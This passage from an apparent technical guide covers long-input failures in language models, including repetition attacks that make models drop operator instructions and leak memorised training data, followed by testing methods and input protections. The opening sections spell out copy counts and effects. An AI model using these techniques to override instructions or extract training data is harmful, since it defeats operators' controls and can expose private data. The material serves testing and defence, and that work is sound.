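They then tried the written backspaces on a more realistic prompt, which instructed GPT-3.5 to answer only from a supplied text and to give a fixed "I don't know" reply to anything else. With 331 copies before the question, one for each character of the prompt up to that point, the model still declined a question about a film. The backspaces would have erased its instructions if it had treated them as commands to delete. With 587 copies, it answered the film question from its own knowledge, and with 2,379 it answered a question about the meaning of life. With 3,831, it responded to a simple question about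 the supplied text as if the question were about a cubic polynomial.

These thresholds are rough because the published script ran each question only once at each number of copies. The 8,000-token version of GPT-4 resisted the technique, but the 32,000-token version failed in similar ways after more than 10,000 copies.

### Repeated words and OpenAI's filters

By October 2023, Dropbox had found that repeated tokens in general could cause the effect. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes a test that placed 16,000 copies of an ordinary English word between two questions. A version of GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window ignored the first question and then repeated a single sentence until it ran out of space.

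OpenAI began refusing prompts that repeated a single token too many times. In January 2024 Breitenbach and Wood found that the API still accepted repeated two-token sequences, and they told OpenAI on 24 January. Five days later, the API was refusing those too. After Dropbox showed that an eight-token request could keep GPT-4 repeating a phrase for ten minutes, OpenAI added a time limit on its servers but did not confirm the behaviour as a bug.

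### Memorised text in ChatGPT's answers

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word. Training a model to act as an assistant makes this much rarer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that repetition could undo much of that protection in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT.

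Researchers asked a language model to repeat one word indefinitely. After several hundred repetitions, it often stopped and wrote unrelated text instead, a behaviour they call divergence. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied directly from the training data. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

The prompts were short. Most of the repetition was in the model's own answer, which becomes part of its context as it writes, so a limit on input length would not have stopped the attack.

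The most effective repeated word produced memorised text 164 times as often as one of the least effective. In a related model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, the chance of continuing to repeat a one-token word fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions, but for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% even after several thousand. Dropbox later caused divergence with two-token sequences, so this was not a general rule. It put thousands of copies in the prompt instead of having the model write them, which may explain the difference.

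### How the researchers verified the text

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues combined four public training datasets into a searchable collection of 9 terabytes. They counted text as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared there verbatim. They chose that threshold by checking news articles written after the datasets were compiled for chance overlaps. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded low-variety text, such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers.

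This method misses many matches. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the model's outputs and found 150 of them, but the collection contained only 70.

As an independent check, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages from ChatGPT, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and asked GPT-3.5 Instruct to continue. It reproduced the missing tokens exactly in 75% of cases. The two models are unlikely to have invented the same endings, so they must have learned the passages from the same sources. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% when prompted the same way, so an assessor who relied on ordinary prompts like these would have missed nearly all of the memorised text.

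The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information. Of the outputs that seemed to contain any, 85.8% had details that also appeared in the collection. The model may have invented the details in the rest, or the collection may not have included their source.

Dropbox's evidence of memorisation is weaker. One GPT-3.5 answer matched a software manual in stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens, all short of the 50-token standard. Memorisation is still the most likely explanation, because two of the stretches are much longer than the longest overlap expected by chance.

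### Attention sinks

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how models treat the first token of a text. Attention shares must add up to 1 even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, so models learn to put the spare attention on the first token, which contributes little to the result. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

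To use the first token this way, the model has to distinguish it from other tokens. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, most tokens in the first attention layer attend to other tokens rather than themselves. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it as the first. In response, one or two neurons in an early layer give the token extremely large internal values, which attract attention in later layers.

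Repetition produces a false mark. In the first layer, all copies of a token have the same value v, because models such as Llama apply position information only to queries and keys. Suppose k other tokens come first, followed by n copies, and the last copy attends to everything equally. The other tokens then have a combined share of

k ÷ (n + k)

If there are 10 other tokens, their share of the result is 10% after 90 copies and 1% after 990. The rest is v, which is what a lone first token would get from attending to itself. In a novel, the values vary from token to token, so their mixture is not close to any single token's value.

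Attention is rarely equal in practice, but Yona and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with unequal shares. After one layer of attention, the difference between the last copy and a lone token is at most

2 × r × k × e^δ ÷ n

Here r is the largest size of any value, and δ is a constant that limits how unequal the shares can be. Since r, k and δ stay fixed, the difference shrinks towards zero as n grows. The researchers extend the proof to models with many layers. The proof does not give the number of copies at which a real model fails, so they measured that separately. Creating a false sink took 450 repetitions in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3.

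The main evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers set the neurons' output to zero. In all four models, this sharply reduced the extreme values at both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same neurons cause both effects.

The paper also describes a small repair that lets the neurons respond only to the first token. In its examples, a repaired model kept repeating as asked instead of diverging, but the paper does not report how often the repair works. The repair did little harm elsewhere. It changed 13 of 15 benchmark scores by less than a point, and the largest drop was 1.83 points.

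The explanation could also account for the lost instructions in Dropbox's tests. In training, developers join many documents with a marker between them, and the model learns to disregard what came before the marker. Nasr and colleagues had already suggested that repetition imitates this marker. If so, a model would ignore a question placed before the repeated text but answer one placed after it, as GPT-3.5 did. But outsiders cannot check whether GPT-3.5 has the same neurons, because its weights are private.

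Some tokens never created a sink in Llama 2, however often the researchers repeated them, and the way the first layer recognises the first token was specific to that model. Some mixtures of different tokens also activated the neurons, and a filter that checks only for exact repetition would miss these mixtures. Yona and colleagues also leave open why a model that has lost track of its position in the text produces memorised text.

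### Tests on later models

Later studies confirmed that repetition makes many models diverge, but found far less memorised text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 12 open models, all of which diverged at least sometimes. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave 500 repetition prompts to each of several Llama models. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) is mainly about input filters but includes a small repetition test on two newer models.

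| Model | Did it diverge? | Verified training text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | Often | More than 10,000 passages |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | In 44% of 3,750 answers | 0.35% of the tokens in those answers |
| Llama 2 70B, before assistant training | In 78% of 500 answers | One answer |
| Three Llama models with assistant training | Not reported | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Not tested |
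| GPT-5-mini | No, it kept repeating | Not tested |

Repetition made Llama 2 70B produce memorised text in only 0.2% of answers, compared with 8.6% for short snippets of Wikipedia.

Nasr and colleagues reported in a 2025 paper that their repetition attack did not work on GPT-4, but Breitenbach and Wood got a long passage of the Bible from it with 12,000 copies of a two-token phrase. The two teams used different phrases and numbers of repetitions, so both results may be right. The passage closely matched one published translation, but it revealed nothing private, because the text appears all over the internet.

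In its 2025 study of long inputs, Chroma also asked models to copy a series of repeated words. The models became less accurate as the series grew, and some wrote words that were not in the input. Because the answer had to be as long as the input, the errors could come from reading a long series, writing one, or both.

None of these studies checked a model from 2026 for memorised text.

### A claim about Gemini in 2026

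*Training Data Vomit* (2026), a self-published article from 5 June, claims an input of 1.5 million identical letters made Gemini 3.5 Flash reveal its training data through Google Search. According to the article, the output included working website code, a personal blog post, and real people's names and email addresses. The article also says Google closed the report as "Intended Behavior" and then quietly fixed the fault.

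Divergence is plausible, since two earlier Gemini models also diverged. The evidence for a leak is weak, because the article shows redacted screenshots and does not match any of the text to an earlier source. Models routinely invent working code and coherent personal writing, though the article argues that they do not. In the test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than 99% of the text in divergent answers matched nothing in the collection.

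Even the size of the input is unclear. The prompt in the article is a request, a few sentences long, for Gemini to run a program that prints the letters. A script that would send them as input appears only in a closing section that the writer labels as satire. If Gemini wrote the letters itself and had Gemini 3's output limit of 65,536 tokens, they would all fit only if each token held about 23 letters on average.

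The supposed fix proves little, because Google may have changed the model or its settings for other reasons. The dates are also confusing, because the writer says the fault had stopped appearing more than a month earlier, but most of the screenshots have file names from 3 and 4 June. The screenshots may show older conversations, but the article doesn't make this clear.

### Leaked text and invented text

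To show that a model has leaked training data, a tester needs a long, exact match with a source that existed before the model's training ended. The matching text also has to be hard to guess. If a model had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would get 50 in a row right with a probability of

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000 trillion

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, as in an alphabetical list of countries, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so a match of that kind is poor evidence of memorisation. Random identifiers are much better evidence. Nasr and colleagues recovered an exact bitcoin address and web links with long random codes, which a model could not have produced by luck.

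Personal details need the same care because a model can invent realistic ones, and the names in AWS's table may be examples. Before treating such details as real, a tester should find the name and address together in an older source. Failing to find a match does not prove they were invented, since even the 9-terabyte collection missed more than half of what a web search found.

A genuine match can also occur without memorisation. An assistant built into a search engine can copy text from a page it has just retrieved, so the tester has to repeat the experiment with search turned off. If the text comes from another customer's conversation, the service has failed to keep its users' conversations separate.

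The tester should also send ordinary prompts of various lengths to the same model to check whether the repeated text caused the leak. The website code would be the easiest part of the Gemini claim to start with, because the writer could publish a long sample and its original source without exposing anyone's personal details.

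## How input limits and long-input behaviour are tested

A system's real limits can differ from its documented ones, so testers have to measure them directly. For example, OpenAI's automatic truncation appears to have cut texts that filled only a third of the context window. Oversized inputs can slow a service or bring it down, so testers need the operator's permission and should preferably work on a separate copy of the system with a spending cap. If another company hosts the model, its rules on testing also apply.

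### Boundary tests

In a boundary test, the tester sends inputs just below, exactly at and just above a limit. If an assistant has 84,000 tokens left for the user's message, the tester sends messages of 83,999, 84,000 and 84,001 tokens. The first two should get normal answers, and the third should get whatever response the operator has chosen, such as a clear error. The 84,000-token message catches a common programming mistake, in which the code accepts only messages below the limit and wrongly rejects one exactly at it.

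Most assistants have several input limits, and each program may count in a different unit. A web page may count characters, while the server counts bytes and the model counts tokens. Most web software stores text in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages, counts most emoji as two characters.

| Text | Length in JavaScript | Bytes in UTF-8 |
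| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 10,000 English letters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 Russian or Arabic letters | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 common Chinese characters | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 simple emoji | 20,000 | 40,000 |

If the web page allows 10,000 characters and the server allows 20,000 bytes, every English message that passes the first check also passes the second. A Chinese message fails the second check at 6,667 characters. A tester who uses only English would miss this mismatch. Software that cuts text at a fixed number of bytes can also split a character in two, so the tester should look for damaged symbols at the end of the text.

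Token counts vary by language, because a tokenizer may represent a common English word as one token but split a word in another language into many. Adding one word to a text doesn't always add one token, so the tester has to recount the whole text after each change.

The tester should also run separate tests that reach the limit with one long message, a long history of short messages, and a large document or tool result. A length check on the message box catches only the first of these.

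### Length fuzzing

Fuzzing means automatically sending a program many varied inputs and watching for unexpected results. AWS advises testers to fuzz prompt length by preparing some prompts that should fit in the context window and some that should not. Prompts that fit should get accurate answers, while oversized ones may get an error or, worse, a nonsensical answer because the model has lost part of its context.

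If the limit is unknown, the tester can double the input's length until the response changes, then repeatedly halve the gap between the longest input that worked and the shortest that failed. If the limit lies between 524,288 and 1,048,576 tokens, the tester can find it exactly with 19 more requests.

This method works only if there is a single limit and exceeding it causes a visible change. OpenAI's "auto" setting seems to meet neither condition, because it appears to limit each item separately and cuts text without an error. To find such a limit, the tester has to vary both the length of the text and how it is divided, and compare the number of tokens sent with the number received.

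Fuzzing can also expose slow code in the tokenizer or server, provided that the tester times long unbroken strings as well as ordinary prose.

Error messages need testing too. AWS considers detailed overflow errors appropriate during development but advises operators to suppress them in production. If an error gives a total of 8,700 tokens, a user who knows that their message had 8,100 can work out that the rest of the prompt has 600. The tester can use the detailed message in the test copy and check that the live service hides it.

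### What to vary and what to record

Testers use inputs below the limits to learn how the system behaves when everything fits. They put the same instruction at the start, middle and end of the prompt, and surround it with different kinds of filler, such as unrelated prose, passages that resemble the answer, and repeated text. In earlier experiments, different kinds of filler sometimes had very different effects at the same length, so a test with only one kind may miss a serious failure.

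Testers can also vary the number of turns, for example by sending 50,000 tokens in one message or spreading them over 25. A good score on the first test doesn't predict a good score on the second, where the software may also shorten the conversation history. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a comparison of memory tests, points out that RULER, a popular benchmark for long prompts, never involves a second interaction.

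The tester changes one condition at a time and records the same measurements for every request:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Error code, or a label on the answer | Whether the software rejected the input or stopped the answer early |
| Tokens sent and tokens received | A silent cut |
| Whether the model follows a harmless marker instruction | Whether the operator's instructions still have an effect |
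| Accuracy on facts at several depths | Which parts of the text the model can use |
| Refusals of harmful test requests and of harmless counterparts | Whether the model has become less cautious or merely confused |
| Time to first token, and memory in use | Strain on the server |
| Cost of each request | Who pays for long inputs, and how much |
| Time until short requests work normally again | Whether the service recovers without help |

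A marker instruction might be to end every answer with the word "heron". A program can check for the word, and nothing bad happens if the model leaves it out.

OWASP's *Input threats* suggests that logs may also include timestamps, session identifiers and request rates, subject to privacy and legal limits. The record should also include the model's version and the software's settings, since either can change between tests.

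### Separating a cut from poor reading

A model can answer a long prompt wrongly because the relevant text never reached it or because it received the text and used it badly. The following results are invented. The tester runs each test 20 times. In each test, the system prompt contains the heron instruction, and the user's text has one made-up fact near the start and another near the end.

| Test (invented results) | Tokens sent | Tokens received | Marker followed | Early fact correct | Late fact correct |
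| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A. Short text | 8,000 | 8,000 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| B. Longer text | 60,000 | 60,000 | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| C. Very long text, automatic cut on | 120,000 | 72,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| D. Same text, automatic cut off | 120,000 | 120,000 | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In test B the model received the whole text, so its seven wrong answers about the early fact come from poor use of the text. A gap as large as 20 versus 13 correct answers would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The single missed marker is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

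In test C, 48,000 tokens were cut, including the instruction and the early fact. In test D, with all the text present, the model found the early fact in 11 runs, so about 9 of the 20 failures in test C would probably have happened anyway and the cut caused the other 11. An operator who looked only at the answers in test C might pay for a better model when a setting causes most of the failures.

If a system doesn't report how many tokens the model received, the tester can move a test fact through the text in small steps. If accuracy drops from nearly 100% to zero between two neighbouring positions, the software has probably cut the text there. A gradual decline suggests that the model received the text but used it poorly.

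Published benchmarks can also fail to distinguish truncated prompts from poor reading of long inputs. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested models at up to 32,768 tokens and truncated the prompt for any model with a smaller context window. The paper notes that a model could still succeed if the remaining text happened to contain the fact it needed. If the software keeps half the prompt and the facts are spread evenly, a model that finds every fact it receives scores about 50%, as would a model that receives the whole prompt but misses half the facts.

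### Needle-in-a-haystack tests and RULER

Chroma's experiments with hidden sentences were a variation on the needle-in-a-haystack test. In the standard version, the tester hides the same sentence at many depths in texts of many lengths and displays the results as a grid. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, hidden in an essay by the programmer Paul Graham. The Lucie model originally found the sentence at every depth in texts of up to about 4,256 tokens. After further training for a window of 32,000 tokens, it found the sentence at almost every depth in texts of up to nearly 34,000 tokens, with two exceptions 10% to 30% of the way into texts of more than 32,000 tokens.

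This is a good check that a model can reach every part of its window, but it is easy because the sentence stands out from the essay and shares words with the question. *NOLIMA* (2025) removes most of the overlap in wording. For example, the text might mention that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the tester would ask who has been to Paris. The model has to connect the two through its general knowledge.

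Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, extended the needle test to 13 tasks in four groups:

| Group | Example of a task |
| --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Find one number among many similar ones, or find several at once |
| Tracing | Given X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, scattered through the text, list every variable equal to 12345 |
| Aggregation | List the most common words in a long series |
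| Question answering | Answer from one passage hidden among unrelated ones |

One study tested 17 models with 500 examples of each task at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on the simple needle test, which asks a model to find a piece of information planted in a long text. But most declined sharply on the full set of tasks as the input grew.

The models gave different kinds of wrong answers. At 128,000 tokens, the open model Yi-34B copied more than 80% of its output on one word-counting task from the worked example at the start of the prompt. A Mistral model listed common English words such as "the" and "a" without counting the words in the text. This difference can't be seen from a score alone, so testers should keep the full answers.

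RULER gives one score per length, with no breakdown by position. Hsieh and colleagues also had no easy way to check that the artificial tasks predict performance on real ones. To stop models from refusing or explaining, they added the beginning of the answer to each prompt, so the results don't measure refusals. Some of the tasks get harder as the text grows, according to *HeadInfer* (2025), so a falling score doesn't isolate the effect of length.

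### Effective context length as a number

Testers turn such scores into an effective context length by choosing a threshold. The effective length is the longest tested input at which a model's average score stays above that threshold. Hsieh and colleagues used 85.6%, the average score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half stayed above the threshold at that length.

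The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and changing it can reorder the models. The table applies two other thresholds to the published scores.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length at 80% | At 85.6% | At 90% |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | 128,000 or more | 128,000 or more | 128,000 or more |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
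| GLM4 9B | 1 million | 128,000 or more | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| LWM 7B | 1 million | 4,000 | Under 4,000 | Under 4,000 |

GLM4 beats Llama 3.1 70B at the lowest threshold and loses to it at the highest. LWM scores below the original threshold even on short inputs, although its score declines more slowly than most, from 82.3% at 4,000 tokens to 65.0% at 128,000.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures illustrate the method but are too old to guide a purchase in 2026. An average can also hide a complete failure. A model that scores 100% on twelve tasks and 0% on the thirteenth averages 92.3% and passes every threshold in the table.

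An operator can avoid this by setting a threshold for each task that matters. For an assistant that answers questions about contracts, the effective length might be the longest tested input at which it answers at least 95% of questions correctly, provided it also does so at every shorter tested length.

### Tests built on whole novels

Novels can test how a model handles long input because an answer may depend on events hundreds of pages apart. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a test built on 67 works, nearly all novels, that average about 127,000 tokens. Of these, 63 were published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each pair containing one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it judges both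 claims in a pair correctly.

Requiring a model to judge both claims in a pair correctly helps expose lucky answers. One model rejected a true claim because it denied that a key had been in a certain wooden chest, then accepted the same detail when judging the false claim. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model reads worse than a guesser, because a model that always answers "true" gets half the claims right but no pairs.

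GPT-4o had the highest score, with 55.8% of pairs correct. Human readers agreed with the original labels on 97.4% of a sample of 152 claims. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the gap, because the human figure counts single claims, on which GPT-4o scored about 77%. If the sample consisted of 76 complete pairs, the readers got at least 72 of them (94.7%) right, which is still far ahead of GPT-4o.

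NoCha shows that needle tests predict little about performance on harder long-input tasks. GPT-4 Turbo had a perfect score on the simple needle test at 128,000 tokens but judged only 40.2% of NoCha's pairs correctly. The six commercial models averaged 41.6% on claims that required the whole book, and only 59.8% even on claims that a reader could check from one or two sentences.

Karpinska and colleagues better isolated the effect of added text by testing the same claims about short stories twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 points with the collection, while the Gemini models changed much less. All the models made mistakes even with the single story, so length was only part of the difficulty.

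A model's score can depend on how refusals are counted. Gemini 1.5 Pro's interface declined about half of the requests, probably for copyright reasons, and the researchers left these out of its score. Of the remaining 514 pairs, it judged 247 correctly, or 48.1%. Counting the refusals as failures would lower its score to 247 of 1,001, or 24.7%. An operator whose users need answers should report both figures.

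More recent tests also use very long texts. *LongBench v2* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from March 2025, at 67.2% on texts of up to 32,000 words, 56.3% on medium ones and 71.0% on texts of 128,000 to 2 million words. The model probably scored highest on the longest group because those questions are easier for it, rather than because it reads longer texts better, so comparing the groups doesn't measure the effect of length. Fiction.liveBench, which Epoch AI describes, measures that effect better by shortening each of 30 stories to several lengths while keeping the details needed for its 36 questions.

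### Books the model already knows

A model that has memorised a book can answer questions about it without using the copy in its prompt. If a tester pastes in *The Great Gatsby* and the software cuts the last chapter, the model can still describe the ending, so the test does not detect the cut.

Changing the characters' names is not enough to prevent this. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels that another benchmark had altered this way, the model recognised the originals and identified the changes. Four of the books in NoCha are classics that were probably in the models' training data, but leaving them out lowers GPT-4o's score only to 55.3%. The other 63 were new in 2024. Developers may since have trained models on them or on reviews and summaries of them, so a test built on recent books has to keep adding newer ones.

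The simplest check is to ask every question without supplying the book. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions correctly this way and 70% with the book. If it can answer from memory whenever its reading fails, and the two are independent, the share it can answer by reading is

(70% − 40%) ÷ (100% − 40%) = 50%

A tester can also change a fact that matters to the plot, such as where a meeting takes place, and ask about it. If the model gives the changed answer, it used the prompt, while the original answer suggests that it relied on memorised text. Testers can avoid the problem of memorised text by writing new text, as long as nobody publishes it before the test.

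### Load tests

A load test measures how many requests a service can handle at once and what happens beyond that. The example server in the discussion of memory has room for 524,288 tokens, or four prompts of 131,072. The tester sends a steady stream of short questions to establish a baseline, then runs long prompts alongside them, increasing the number sent at once from one to five. The fifth cannot fit, so the test shows whether the server makes it wait, evicts another request or fails. The most important measurement is how long the short questions wait for their first token.

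A test program can hide a slowdown if each simulated user waits for an answer before sending another request. Ten such users send ten requests per second when answers take 1 second, but only one every 2 seconds when answers take 20 seconds. The load on the overloaded server therefore falls in a way it would not with real users. A program that sends requests on a fixed schedule avoids this.

Sending the same long text repeatedly can also make the server look faster than it would be with new text, because prompt caching lets it skip most of the prefill. The tester should change the opening words each time and test cached prompts separately. Measuring the slowest 1% of requests takes thousands of requests, since 1% of 100 is only one request.

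After the load stops, the tester keeps sending short questions until the waiting time returns to the baseline. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* lists JMeter and Gatling, which simulate many users, and Toxiproxy, which simulates slow or broken connections. Breaking a connection during a long prefill shows whether the server keeps processing the abandoned request.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists resource exhaustion under infrastructure, as one of its 32 tests. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, and OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for early-stage work. None of the test titles mentions truncation or context length, so a tester who uses the guide as a checklist should add boundary tests and marker instructions. The tester can also base load tests on the input floods in OWASP's older list.

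### How many runs a rare failure needs

A model's answers vary from run to run, so one success doesn't show that a failure is rare. If a failure has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs enough clean runs that a system with a 1% failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time:

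0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That takes 299 runs without a failure, or about 300. As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the rate.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
| ---: | ---: |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total to reach the same conclusion about a 1% rate. In the invented results above, the model followed the marker in all 20 runs with the short text, but its true failure rate could still be almost 14%.

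The runs have to be separate trials of the same condition. If 300 runs are split evenly across ten lengths and none fails, the 30 runs at each length rule out only failure rates above about 10% at that length. Repeating an identical prompt on a system set to give the same answer every time adds no information, so the tester has to vary the filler or the wording. A 1% failure rate may still be too high, because it means 10,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

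Tests on long inputs take a long time to repeat. A full run of RULER at 32,000 tokens takes about 9 hours on one chip, according to *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025). *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) reports about four days for a model with a window of 1 million tokens, even after cutting the number of examples per task from 500 to 100 for inputs of 256,000 tokens or more. A tester who sees no failures in 100 runs can rule out a failure rate of 3%, while 500 runs without a failure would rule out a rate of 0.6%. The longest inputs are therefore tested least thoroughly, although they are often the most likely to fail.

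A plan with five lengths, three positions, three fillers and two turn counts has 90 combinations. Running each one 300 times takes 27,000 requests. A smaller plan runs each combination 20 times, which takes 1,800 requests, and reserves the 300-run tests for the combinations where a failure would do the most harm.

### Manual testing

Automated tests find only the failures they were designed to detect. Giskard's *Denial Of Service*, for example, describes a ready-made test that tries to make an agent write extremely long answers or use too much computing power. That test was not designed to check whether a rule is missing from a summary. OWASP's *AI security testing* warns that each of the testing tools it lists covers only some of the threats.

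People who explore a system by hand can follow up on anything strange. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The participants had tried to make language models misbehave, mostly out of curiosity or for fun. The researchers describe the activity as manual, non-malicious and limit-seeking, meaning that people tested the limits of what a model would do. Participants shared ideas online and often worked by intuition, trying something and reacting to the answer. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attempt.

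Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. None of the techniques involves overflowing the context window, although the researchers noted prompt length and the context window as topics in the interviews. The list records only what the interviewees described, so the absence doesn't show that overflow was ineffective. Within six months, contestants in HackAPrompt were using overflow to win points. One team didn't notice the technique at first because its testing program capped answers, so automated testing can hide a failure.

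Two habits from the interviews are useful in formal tests. Some people started a new session to clear the accumulated context. If a failure disappears in a fresh session, the history probably contributed to it. People also regenerated the same answer many times. One interviewee described others who got 12 toxic answers out of 100 and called the model "12% toxic". With that many runs, the true rate for that prompt could be about 6% to 20%, and it could be very different for another prompt. Stopping at the first bad answer shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

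Most of the people interviewed had no organised way to record their prompts and results, and many thought they should have one. Developers change their models often, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. Without a record of the exact text, settings and date, nobody can tell whether a developer has fixed a fault or the tester has failed to reproduce it.

Testing works best when manual testing comes first and automated testing follows. A person notices that an assistant has ignored an instruction after a long paste, saves the whole session, and cuts the text down to the minimum that still causes the failure. A program then repeats that case 300 times, at several lengths and with different filler text, and runs it again after every change to the model, the system prompt or the software around them.

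## How systems are protected against oversized inputs

An operator can check a request at several points between its arrival and the model's answer, and each check prevents only some failures. The checks that need the least computation should come first, because counting bytes takes almost no computation compared with running a model on a long prompt.

| Protection, in order | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
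| --- | --- | --- |
| Byte limit before parsing | Huge inputs that exhaust memory | Text that is small in bytes but too long for the model |
| Token count of the assembled prompt | Silent cuts | Poor reading of text that fits |
| Space reserved for instructions and output | A lost system prompt or a cut-off answer | Instructions that the model receives but ignores |
| Clear error | Users who don't know why they got no answer | The text still needs shortening |
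| Token budget per user | One account running up the bill | Attacks through many accounts |
| Limit on simultaneous work | One user filling the server's memory | Many users filling it together |
| Timeout | Requests that never end | Wasted work, repeated if the app tries again |
| Isolated processes | One crash stopping the whole service | Loss of the requests in the crashed process |

### Byte limits and token counts

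A server can enforce a byte limit before it parses a request. Anthropic's limit for an ordinary request was 32 MB in October 2025, according to its *HTTP errors*, and had risen to 128 MB by late 2026. Limits this high leave room for images and PDFs, but a text-only assistant needs far less. For example, 84,000 tokens of English take up about 336,000 bytes, so a 2 MB limit would leave a wide margin for other languages. Cloudflare's own maximum upload size starts at 100 MB, but site owners can set a lower one.

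A 2 MB input limit would have prevented the integer error in llama.cpp's tokenizer, which took more than 2 GB of text to trigger. It would not prevent every tokenizer slowdown, since an unbroken string of 300,000 characters fits within the limit and can take billions of steps to process. The program that counts tokens therefore needs its own time limit.

Next, the application assembles the whole prompt and counts its tokens. AWS advises operators to check the final length after tokenization, and to do so in ordinary code rather than through an instruction in the prompt. An instruction to ignore overlong messages would take effect only after the model had processed the text, and only if it was still in the prompt.

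The free service described in Anthropic's *Token counting* counts the system prompt, tool descriptions, images and PDFs along with the messages. It rejects requests that use some of Anthropic's own tools, such as web search, so an application can get their full size only from the usage figures returned with the answer. In October 2025 Anthropic described the count as an estimate that could differ slightly from the actual number, so it makes sense to leave a small margin.

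### An admission rule with numbers

An admission rule decides whether a request may reach the model. Let F be the tokens in the fixed instructions and tool descriptions, H the history, R the retrieved text, U the user's text and O the space reserved for output. If W is the context window and B is what remains of the user's token budget, the application accepts a request only if both of these are true:

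F + H + R + U + O ≤ W

F + H + R + U + O ≤ B

For example, the assistant with a 128,000-token window has an F of 6,000, an R of 10,000 and an O of 8,000, and each user has a daily budget of 300,000 tokens. One user pastes in *The Great Gatsby* and asks three questions about it, each with a 1,000-token answer. Another user submits a long report. The software retrieves new passages for each question and discards the old ones.

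| Request | History | User's text | Total | Budget left | Decision |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
| Novel and first question | 20,000 | 72,000 | 116,000 | 300,000 | Accept |
| Second question | 93,000 | 500 | 117,500 | 191,000 | Accept |
| Third question | 94,500 | 500 | 119,000 | 80,500 | Refuse, over budget |
| Another user's report | 20,000 | 90,000 | 134,000 | 300,000 | Refuse, over the window |

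The third question is only 500 tokens long, but the software would have to send the whole novel again with it. An operator who uses prompt caching could charge less for the repeated text, so that people with several questions about one document don't use up their allowance so quickly.

The application should deduct a request's total tokens, including those reserved for output, when it accepts the request, and return the unused output tokens afterwards. If it waited until after the answer, a user with 120,000 tokens left could send ten requests of 116,000 tokens at once, and all ten would be accepted. It also has to repeat the check before every call to the model, because an agent's tools can add a lot of text after the first call.

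### Why a character count alone can fail

A character limit on the message box doesn't cover most of the model's input. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The question is 41 characters long, or about 10 tokens, but the full request is 403 tokens because it also includes a description of a weather tool.

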